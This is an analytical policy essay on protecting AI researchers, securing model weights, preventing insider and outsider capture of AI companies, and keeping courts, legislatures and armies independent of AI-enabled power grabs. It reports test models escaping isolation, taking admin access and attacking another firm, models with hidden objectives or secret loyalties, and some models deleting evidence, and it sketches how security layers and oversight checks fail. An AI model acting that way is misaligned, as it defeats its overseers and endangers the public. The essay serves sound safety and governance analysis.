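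One option is a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection. The US Marshals guard witnesses around the clock, move them and usually give them new names. Frazier doubts that AI experts would accept a new name, but thinks some might move. For instance, a researcher who works remotely from a rural area could move to a city with more police. Housing many experts in the same city would save money but make them easier to find.

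The programme would have to be voluntary, because the US constitution limits the government's power to interfere with people's movements. Researchers might still have little choice if a company gave its most important work only to members, because refusing to join would mean giving up that work. Members would also have to trust the government with their addresses, routines and children's names.

Frazier also suggests subsidising companies that improve their own security. This raises fewer concerns about civil liberties, since employees deal with their employer instead of the state and can move to a company that protects them better. But much of the money would be wasted if it went to companies that would have paid for security anyway. Frazier repeats Sam Altman's statement that Meta offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and a company that can afford such bonuses can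 afford guards. A subsidy would do more for small start-ups and outside evaluators. Officials could also withdraw a subsidy, as they could a contract, from a company that refused a demand.

The least expensive proposal is for companies to share information with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Senior staff would tell a trusted group of officials about trips abroad, worrying emails and suspicious activity. Frazier accepts that this would work only if experts trusted the officials not to use the information for political ends, and cites Vavilov as someone whose own government was the greatest danger to him. Under this proposal, Anthropic's executives would have been reporting their travel plans to the US government in the spring of 2026, when it was trying to blacklist their company.

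Such an arrangement would also need to protect the people whom companies report. Android Authority quotes Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, who calls suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and says they often concern vague or innocent behaviour. Reynolds fears that officials will apply a new label, "anti-tech extremism", to lawful opponents of the AI industry. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes a bulletin from a regional fusion center, an office where police and other agencies pool information, about anti-AI feeling on social media. If companies add thousands of reports about angry customers, the police may find it harder to notice the few that matter.

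A narrower arrangement would avoid much of this. Agencies could warn experts about specific dangers without collecting their travel plans, and US intelligence agencies already have a duty to warn the intended victim when they learn of a planned killing or kidnapping. Companies could report specific threats of violence and leave out political opinions. Frazier wants clear accountability and suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body. But President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, so it would be a fragile safeguard against a president.

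### What protection costs

Companies already spend large sums protecting a few people. Lin reports that Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his base salary, and $1.29 million protecting his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The money paid for guards, home surveillance, and private cars with drivers. Anthropic's board decided that year that the two and their families needed more protection, citing security studies and growing media attention. The company did not publish its spending for 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the cost is rising.

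Meta spent far more on its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about $22.5 million in total. It spent about $8.5 million directly on his security and gave him another $14 million to protect himself and his family.

Protecting every key person would quickly become expensive for governments or companies. Frazier puts the cost of witness protection at a little more than $80,000 per person per year, and notes that a team of just 200 researchers led the Chinese developer DeepSeek's progress. For a group that size, witness protection would cost a little more than $16 million a year.

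| Basis of the estimate | Cost per person per year | Cost for 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier's figure for witness protection | $80,000 | $16 million |
| Wages for one guard at all hours, at $22 an hour | About $193,000 | About $39 million |
| Spending on Dario Amodei in 2025 | $2.75 million | $550 million |

Neither $80,000 nor $2.75 million is a good estimate of the cost of protecting a typical researcher. Witness protection is cheap because witnesses go into hiding, and they may need few guards once nobody knows where they live. A researcher who keeps the same name, goes to the same office and speaks at conferences cannot hide this way, and Frazier agrees that protecting such people would cost more. Even a single guard at all hours would cost more than twice his $80,000, before equipment, training or the contractor's profit.

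Amodei's figure is too high for a different reason. He is the public face of one of the world's best-known AI companies, and strangers have threatened him by name. The engineer who maintains the access controls for Claude's weights is much less widely known, so he or she probably doesn't need a driver, but may need good locks, a number to call and help with a sick parent.

A sensible budget would therefore pay for expensive protection for perhaps a dozen people and much cheaper support for the rest. The total might well be closer to $16 million than to $550 million, but it would depend mostly on how many people needed guards. No rich company has a duty to protect outside evaluators, so they are likely to go without guards, as most councillors already do.

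### Making people less pivotal

Guards matter less if an attacker would gain little by removing or corrupting the person they protect. Deputies help if they do some of the real work before they need to take over. Written records also help, especially of failed approaches and the reasons for decisions. Wellerstein found that nuclear projects often kept this knowledge only in people's heads. A succession plan settles in advance who takes over and who confirms the appointment, so that rivals do not have to fight over it during a crisis.

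A leader whom nobody can replace is a tempting target and is also very hard to dismiss. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned. Frazier recalls that employees had made clear they saw him as uniquely able to lead the company.

Succession plans need particular care for people whose job includes refusing approval, such as the head of safety testing, because anyone who wants a more compliant successor has a reason to remove them. A company can weaken that motive by letting an independent board choose the replacement and by publishing the standards the replacement must apply.

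Dividing authority protects against corruption as well as loss. After the Snowden leaks, the National Security Agency began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. Such a rule can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that ten administrators can each copy a model's weights, and that each has a 2% chance of being bribed or coerced in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one administrator is bribed or coerced that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If copying the weights takes two administrators, the relevant risk is that at least two are bribed or coerced, which has a chance of about 1.6%.

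The real benefit is smaller if the risks to the two administrators are not independent. A manager who can dismiss both can pressure both, and so can a government. The two should therefore answer to different people. Requiring a second person also causes delay, so it may be better to let anyone on duty use emergency powers, such as shutting down a dangerous system.

Developers can also give fewer people access to model weights. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security for the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups while everyone else worked much as before.

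These remedies can make secrets easier to steal, because each deputy is one more person who knows them and a well-written manual is useful to a thief. A company should therefore spread knowledge widely if it worries mainly about losing people, but limit it to a few people if it worries mainly about theft. The best compromise is probably to share the reasons for decisions widely within the company and give few people access to the model weights.

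### May a state attack civilian scientists in war?

The law offers another kind of protection. In an armed conflict, the rule of distinction allows each side to attack combatants but not civilians. The rule binds all states as customary law, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also sets it out for the states that have joined.

Civilians lose this protection while they take "a direct part in hostilities". In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross issued guidance that set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to do military harm or to kill, injure or destroy, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to help one side against the other. The Red Cross generally considers weapons research and design too indirect to count. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model in San Francisco would clearly keep this protection,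 even if an army later used the model. An engineer who adjusted a targeting system during an operation would probably lose it.

Not all governments accept such a narrow test. Frazier quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who thinks that decisions about direct participation usually have to be made case by case, and that this can be more precise than a fixed formula. Frazier worries that a loose standard lets a state justify almost any target. He says the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants. A single military contract could therefore put an engineer at risk, though it is unclear how much work for the armed forces would be enough.

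Frazier contrasts the manual with a 1989 memorandum on the American ban on assassination by Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer. Frazier takes Parks to mean that killing civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons programme would violate the ban. This appears to be a misreading, because Parks wrote that the Manhattan Project's civilians had been important enough to be lawful targets, and that attacking such people would not be assassination. If so, Parks broadly agrees with the view Frazier finds in the manual, and AI experts would have to rely on the Red Cross's narrower test for protection.

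Experts' safety depends on where they work as well as what they do. A data centre that runs military operations can be a lawful target, and an attack that kills civilians inside it can still be lawful if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings. Moving researchers onto an army base would protect them from lone attackers but put them in more danger during a war.

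Outside an armed conflict, the law of war does not apply, and killing a foreign scientist is ordinarily murder. But the law offers weak protection, because a state can kill in secret and deny it, as several probably have. Clearer rules would mainly influence governments that care about being seen to obey them.

### When protection does harm

Protection can cut people off from ordinary life. Scientists at Los Alamos lived with their families in a closed town, where censors read their letters and they could discuss their work only with close colleagues. Few AI researchers would accept this today. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota. Isolation could also damage researchers' judgement, because people who talk only to their own team may stop hearing from outsiders who think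 the project is dangerous.

Whoever provides protection also gains power over the people protected. A guard knows where someone goes and whom they meet, and the guard's employer can find out. An executive who thinks the government might withdraw protection after a dispute has one more reason to give in. Protection can also become confinement. Frazier observes that about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had spent time at American universities, and that the United States might have delayed the company by stopping them from going home. He does not recommend this, but it illustrates how a government that sees experts as strategic assets may start to treat them as property. People under protection should therefore be able to choose their guards, see the rules of the arrangement and leave it without losing their jobs.

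Vetting staff also creates sensitive records. In 2015, the US government revealed that hackers had stolen records of background checks on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The records included millions of fingerprints and many of the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relatives, foreign contacts and some of their medical history. American officials suspected China. The government had collected this information to find out who might be open to blackmail, and the theft gave the hackers much of what they would need to blackmail them. An AI company that vets its staff should collect as little as it can, store the files separately and delete them when people leave.

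The harm can extend to people outside the company. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) draws on job advertisements and an interview with the company's security staff. In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an analyst to investigate global threats, including "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. In the interview, a security manager said that a contractor, Samdesk, had warned the company that protest organisers had changed their starting time. With an hour's notice, Anthropic brought an executive into a hotel through the service entrance. Another manager said the aim was to become "proactive and predictive and preventative".

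The evidence is weaker than the headline of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) suggests. The article itself points out that none of it proves that Anthropic can predict who will commit a crime, or that it investigated anyone at the protest. There is also no evidence that Anthropic used Claude for this work. Anthropic forbids customers to use its products for predictive policing.

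Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but Ulaş (2026) reports in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* that the company rejects the allegations. In July, the company had told the Wall Street Journal that its "person-of-interest process" helps it notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. Some of the people it reported to the police were already on its list.

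Avoiding a protest seems harmless, since the protesters could still protest. The list of persons of interest is more worrying, because the people on it may not know they are listed and have no obvious way to challenge it. Companies also have reasons to report too many people. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who notes that a company may be liable if it stays silent and a crime follows. He expects AI companies to report more people as the companies become more hated, knowing that some of those people should not be reported to the police.

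Even an accurate method of identifying attackers would flag mostly harmless people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 50,000 people post furious messages about an AI company and five of them would try to hurt someone. A method that caught four of the five and flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 504 people, about 500 of whom would be harmless.

A security team cannot ignore such signals, given the attacks and threats of 2026. But it can look for preparations for violence instead of hostile opinions, have a person review each case before anyone calls the police, and delete the records of people found to be harmless. Someone outside the team should check that it does these things, because the team will be blamed for missing an attacker but probably not for listing hundreds of critics.

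## How can AI companies be protected from capture?

Institutional capture occurs when someone takes control of a company and uses it for their own purposes instead of its intended ones. It can happen even if all the company's key people are protected. Outsiders may attempt it by planting an agent on the staff, coercing executives with threats, or stealing the model that makes the company worth controlling. Insiders may attempt it by taking sole control of the company's best AI or secretly changing whom that AI serves.

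Defences against outsiders can make insiders more dangerous. If only a dozen people are allowed to use a model, a spy has fewer people to bribe, but fewer honest employees can see how those dozen use it. A company therefore needs security that also restricts the people who run it.

### Five levels of security for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes what it would take to stop attackers from copying a model's weights. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier developers. It lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting old software flaws to bribery and extortion. It also defines five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

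| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
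| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, tests of employees' integrity, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, personal protection for executives, eight layers |

The extra layers matter because a strong attacker will get through some of them. If each layer independently stopped half of a state's attempts, about 25% of attempts would get past two layers, 6% past four and 0.4% past eight. Independence is hard to achieve. For example, an administrator who holds the keys to three layers could be bribed to open all three.

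RAND's model includes insiders only from level 3, although they are among the biggest risks for a company at level 2. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Letting researchers use a model only through software that prevents them from copying it would partly solve the problem.

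Limits on outgoing data work in a similar way. A 2-terabyte model would take about 230 days to transfer over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the security team time to notice. The experts disagreed about this too, and some believed such limits would severely harm legitimate use.

Algorithmic insights, the methods that make training more efficient, are also worth stealing. A later RAND study extends the five levels to cover them. They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people, and an engineer can memorize some of them.

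RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. It also warned that companies would find it much harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services carried out operations at home. RAND's security levels concern theft, so they offer little protection from a chief executive who is already authorized to use the model.

### Where developers stand in 2026

In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of the research group Palisade guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. Anthropic had also adopted at least one level 4 measure, allowing only approved software to run. If these estimates are right, developers can probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence agency.

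Even level 3 may be too high a rating. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began the restricted release of its Mythos preview, unauthorised users reached it through access that the company had given to a contractor. The previous month, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and information about Mythos.

OpenAI had a more serious failure that summer, when models it was testing escaped from their isolated environment. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the models gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. They also attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A human thief with a similarly capable model might exploit the same weaknesses.

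Anthropic has since delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, partly to improve security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Six weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses but hardly enough to move up one of RAND's security levels, since some of the measures RAND describes could take years to put in place.

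### A national effort to reach level 5

Companies have a commercial reason to stop ordinary thieves, but probably not to pay for level 5. The Palisade talk's guess was that level 5 might cost a third of an AI company's budget and take five years. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that did not, and it would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state stole or sabotaged its model.

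In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo therefore proposes a two-to-three-year programme coordinated by the White House. Government agencies would develop more secure hardware and software and then build pilot data centres. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would stage realistic attacks on important AI systems. In some of these, the attackers would have an employee's login details, to find out what a rogue insider could do.

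The part of the plan that concerns staff has three elements:

- Agencies would design background checks for people with sensitive access. The checks would have to be quick enough not to cripple hiring, and might need exceptions to employment law, as already exist for nuclear plants.
- Every way of reaching the weights would have technical barriers that prevent one insider from copying or altering them alone.
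- Staff would know whom in government to contact about threats or suspicious approaches. People who could undermine security on their own might receive special protection.

If the technical barriers worked, few people would need that special protection. Because the barriers cover tampering as well as theft, they would also protect against capture from inside better than RAND's original security levels would.

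The programme risks making companies more dependent on their own government in order to protect them from foreign ones. The NSA would learn the weaknesses of every developer's systems, and officials could shut out employees by failing them in a background check. Nevo wants the tools to be available before anyone decides whether to require them, and companies could run many of them without officials on site. But the government would own the largest data centres, and a company that kept its best model in one would find it much harder to refuse a demand like the Pentagon's.

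### Safeguards against a company's own leaders

Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat inside an AI project, because they may have, or demand, permissions that nobody else has. It asks developers to adopt measures against singular loyalty, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

| Measure | What it blocks | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for how models behave | Open use of AI to break the law or escape oversight | Management, unless a law or contract also contains the rules |
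| Audits for secret loyalties | Hidden loyalties that ordinary tests miss | Management, by refusing auditors access |
| Access controls that bind executives | Tampering, and private use of models without safeguards | Executives with authority over the security team |
| Records of computing use | Secret projects and training runs | Whoever runs the records, unless outsiders hold copies |
| Sharing capabilities with several independent parties | Exclusive access | The company, by withholding its next model |

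The rules would require AI systems to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty, and to refuse to help executives escape their board's oversight. Such rules are hard to write because researchers studying how to detect secret loyalties have to build test models that have them, so an honest request can look exactly like a plotter's. Forethought suggests that AI could help with such work only after several people approve it, or could help freely while reviewers later compare the records with each person's duties.

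Someone also has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases. If the AI follows what the rules' writers intended, it could serve intentions that nobody else knows about. A committee with the final say could use the AI to seize power, and an AI that interprets the rules itself may accept a loophole. Forethought has no complete answer, but recommends testing both the rules and the models beforehand on an enormous range of strange cases.

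Audits work only if the auditors have enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Forethought wants auditors to have the training code and its history of changes as well.

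Access controls would make it harder to insert a secret loyalty. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, so the company would still need the audits.

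AI companies could keep records of who ran which model, for what purpose and on how many chips. Large projects deserve the closest attention because they are the most likely to produce a model with a secret loyalty that others can't detect. For high-stakes work, Forethought wants trusted outsiders, including legislators from all major parties, to see the records, so that deleting the company's copy would not be enough to hide misuse.

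How a company should share an AI capability depends on what the capability can be used for. Forethought proposes that companies give hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems, and AI research tools to employees and auditors. AI that is skilled at political strategy should usually be available to the public, since it is most dangerous when only one side has it.

A determined leader could still dismantle many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that removing a safeguard would alert others. This is plausible, but companies have recently abandoned commitments openly and kept working despite criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on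 their own if their models became too dangerous.

Legal duties are harder to drop, but a company can still choose how many of its commitments to make legally binding. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework omits a promise OpenAI made in its older, voluntary one, to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of capability.

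Outsiders have become better able to scrutinise AI companies, but their control over them has improved less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement in November with METR and three other organisations, which includes discussions with staff. Such evaluators may notice a suspicious project that a test of the finished model would miss, but both companies adopted these arrangements voluntarily.

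### What changed at OpenAI after November 2023

Someone inside the company must also be able to overrule its chief executive. OpenAI's board formally had that power. The company was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

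The board explained little more than that. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

The crisis suggests that a board cannot remove a popular leader unless it has persuaded the staff. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion people often draw, that a nonprofit cannot control an AI company. Staff support protected Altman from what most employees saw as a mistake, but it would protect a popular leader who was dangerous just as well.

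OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after agreeing to conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance.

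The power to delay a model may be more useful to a board than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because the board can use it early and often without risking the whole company. The board still needs to know when to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject recommendations from its internal safety group, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee, but the committee can oversee these decisions only if it hears about the disagreements.

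Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is equipped for this. Its members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. By September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The conditions required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI had not yet named one.

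### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic disclosed a different division of power on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

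The seven co-founders decide most other questions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, which is enough to win any vote that needs a simple majority. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the founders can give away their ordinary shares without losing this vote. It lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share.

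The structure is strong against capture from outside, because an investor or a foreign government could buy every share on the market without winning control. It is weaker against the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. The trust's directors could in principle dismiss Amodei, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

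Employees might therefore decide the outcome of a dispute at Anthropic, as they did at OpenAI. The founders would have to win over enough of them, which limits the founders' power as long as those employees are well informed and free to disagree. The founders might also disagree among themselves. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain control once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees may be good at choosing directors but poor at recognising a dangerous training run.

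### Staff who can object, and what happens when AI replaces them

Employees can also stop a capture by reporting it, if they can afford the financial risk. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Even without such an agreement, a researcher with much of their wealth in company shares has a strong reason to keep quiet, because a scandal would lower the share price.

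California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The protection covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a problem, and brief directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director or executive, the company must leave that person out of the briefing, so a chief executive cannot use the channel to learn who is complaining about them.

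The law has gaps that matter for capture. It does not cover most engineers, who may be the first to notice a strange change in the training code, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Reports must concern a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines mainly in terms of weapons, crimes that AI commits without human supervision, and loss of control. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not qualify, since it would be under someone's control. An employee might instead have to show that the company had misled the public about its safeguards. Other Californian laws protect staff who report crimes, but building a secret loyalty into a model may not be a crime.

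A good whistleblowing policy also does little good if employees do not trust it. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written policy as reasonable, but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

All these protections would weaken once AI did the research and a plot no longer needed human help. Employees' threat to resign, which brought Altman back, would also lose its force. This could sometimes strengthen a board, which could dismiss a leader without losing the workforce, but only if the board controlled the AI systems and data centres during the dispute. A company should therefore decide in advance who can change the systems' instructions, and should not leave that power with the chief executive.

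Forethought wants people to keep some influence after AI can do their jobs, with separate human teams in charge of different stages of development. This would slow a company down, and the company would be more tempted to cut the teams as they became less useful for ordinary work. A few dozen people might be enough for oversight, provided they understood what the AI was doing and management could not dismiss them all at once.

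AI systems could also be configured to alert independent parties if someone asks them for help with a coup, as Forethought suggests. In Rivasseau's experiment, some models tried to get help for a trapped employee and others deleted the evidence, which shows how much this behavior depends on training. Executives could train their AI to stay silent, and an AI that reported too readily might accuse innocent people. Outside auditors would therefore need to test the reporting regularly by making forbidden requests without warning the company and checking whether the reports reached them.

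## How can public institutions keep working and stay independent?

Auditors and whistleblowers can stop the capture of a company only if an outside body, usually a court, legislature or regulator, can act on what they find. These bodies must also be able to act against the government.

South Korea needed several such institutions at once in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament and the election commission. Some commanders refused their orders, enough members of parliament got into the building to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and voters elected a successor in June. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and that AI loyal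 to an individual leader could remove this protection.

At least five things have to survive the transition:

- Courts have to be able to rule against the executive, and officials have to obey the rulings.
- Legislatures have to be able to inspect what the government does, including in secret, and to refuse it money.
- Elections have to be able to remove leaders. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that Russia holds elections without having a democratic government.
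- Soldiers and machines have to obey only people who are entitled to command them, and only within the law.
- Public agencies have to understand AI well enough to judge a model without relying on its developer.

### Rules for government AI

The United States has few rules that would stop a government from using obedient AI against its opponents. Its limits on autonomous weapons are only Pentagon policy. No specific rules cover the armed forces' use of general-purpose models, although Claude reportedly helped with the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and with choosing targets in Iran. Forethought says developers would have difficulty policing such uses because government contracts often forbid them from keeping any data.

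In its report on coups, Forethought proposes rules that would apply whichever party is in power. Under these rules, government AI should put the law above any leader's instructions. This leaves open how sure the AI must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. An AI that refused every order that might be illegal would be useless in a war, but a clever legal memo would be enough to get around one that refused only when there was no doubt.

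Government AI should also serve the office rather than the party that holds it. An agent might be allowed to draft a minister's budget but not their campaign speech. Without this rule, the governing party would have a huge staff of AI agents at public expense, while the opposition would have to pay for its own.

Armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's AI could not give anyone control of the whole force. The suppliers' own suppliers have to be independent too. If three companies build drones but all use the same developer's model to design or fly them, the army in effect has one supplier.

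No single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Forethought describes two ways to ensure this. An army could keep its present hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to act through those officers. Or the machines could act as one large force, and orders to it would take effect only after several people had approved them. Bigger decisions would need more approvals, and a court could be given a veto.

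More tentatively, Forethought suggests that a country's autonomous weapons should never fire on its own citizens, so human soldiers would have to handle any domestic uprising. It also suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI misbehaves. Such a switch would be a tempting target for a foreign enemy, so an army would have to guard it about as carefully as the weapons.

These measures could slow down the adoption of AI, which is a serious disadvantage if a rival state is less careful. The rules that slow adoption least are therefore the most likely to last. Congress has a regular opportunity to pass them in the defence and intelligence bills it has to approve every year.

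### An unlawful order

Suppose a president expects the legislature to vote the next morning to remove the president from office. That night, the president orders the army to surround the legislature's building with 600 armed machines and let nobody in, claiming there is a terrorist threat. The law forbids the executive to stop the legislature from meeting. This country has adopted all the rules above. Three officials must approve any large operation, and no officer commands more than 20 machines, so the order needs at least 30 officers.

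| Check | How it could stop the order | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI that plans operations | It refuses to draft the plan and alerts a legislative committee | Government lawyers have given it a memo calling the order a lawful emergency measure |
| Three officials who must approve | One of them refuses | The president has replaced them with allies |
| Thirty officers with 20 machines each | Enough of them refuse to leave gaps in the cordon | Each officer believes that all the others have agreed |
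| The AI in the machines, from several suppliers | Some of the machines refuse to act against citizens | Every supplier used the same model, which has a secret loyalty |
| A court with a veto | A judge blocks the order and has the machines switched off | The judge hears of the order too late |

Requiring several officials to approve an order offers little protection if the leader can choose or replace them. Suppose three officials must approve, and each official has a 20% chance of going along with the order, independently of the others. If the law names the three, the chance that all of them agree is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the leader can pick any three from a group of twelve, the chance that at least three of the twelve are willing is about 44%.

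Plotters could deceive the officers through the officers' own AI tools. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but almost everyone uses the best one. Plotters hack it and have it tell the whole army at once that the coup has broad support. Seizing a radio station serves the same purpose, but here each officer hears the news from an adviser they trust. Buying from several suppliers does not prevent this if everyone prefers the same product.

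All five checks could also fail without any disloyalty. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. If the president in the example did this, the planning AI, the officials, the officers and the judge might each decide in good faith that the order was lawful, because they would all rely on the same false report. Someone who does not depend on the president for information would have to find out who carried out the attack, since adding a sixth check that relied on the same report would not help.

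### Why courts and legislatures need their own AI

The executive branch currently has the best access to AI. According to Forethought, an executive order gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If AI improves quickly, legislators who question an agency about its models may have weaker tools than the agency does.

AI could also make governments easier to inspect. AI agents produce records of what they do and often of their reasoning, whereas officials can make spoken agreements that leave no record. Forethought wants the law to require agencies to log their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records, which would restrict officials' freedom to delete them. Under its proposal, suspicious behaviour would automatically trigger a report to a congressional committee or to a body like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

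People could not review all of such logs without AI. If an agency's AI agents made a million decisions a day and a human reviewer needed five minutes for each, checking them all would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. If an AI picked out the most suspicious 0.1%, about a dozen people could check those. But that AI must not come from the company that supplied the agents, because it could share a secret loyalty with them and leave out the decisions that would reveal it.

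Institutions also need technical staff to choose these tools and notice when they fail. Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it defunded the office in 1995. Forethought proposes bringing the office back, giving Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI, and letting whistleblowers in secret programmes speak to Congress. Courts have a similar need. In the Anthropic case, judges had to assess whether a developer might sabotage its own model, and both sides had an interest in the answer.

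Hadshar fears that AI will replace court staff who might have objected to a power grab. Judges and legislators should therefore use AI to investigate more, but not to replace people who can refuse to cooperate. They should also be able to compare models from different developers.

### Bringing in experts within days

Governments will also need specialists at short notice, for example if someone steals a frontier model or an AI system starts spreading across networks. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI policy, finds in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that most Americans with the right skills work outside the government, which cannot bring them in fast enough under existing rules. Even expedited hiring usually takes three to six months. A top-level security clearance takes at least six months and often a year or more, and setting up accounts and equipment normally takes a few weeks.

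The legal routes for bringing in outside experts are also restrictive. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but not from for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant experts. Another lets them hire consultants, but not for work that regular employees already do. People who are not US citizens make up a large share of the country's AI talent, but they cannot get security clearances.

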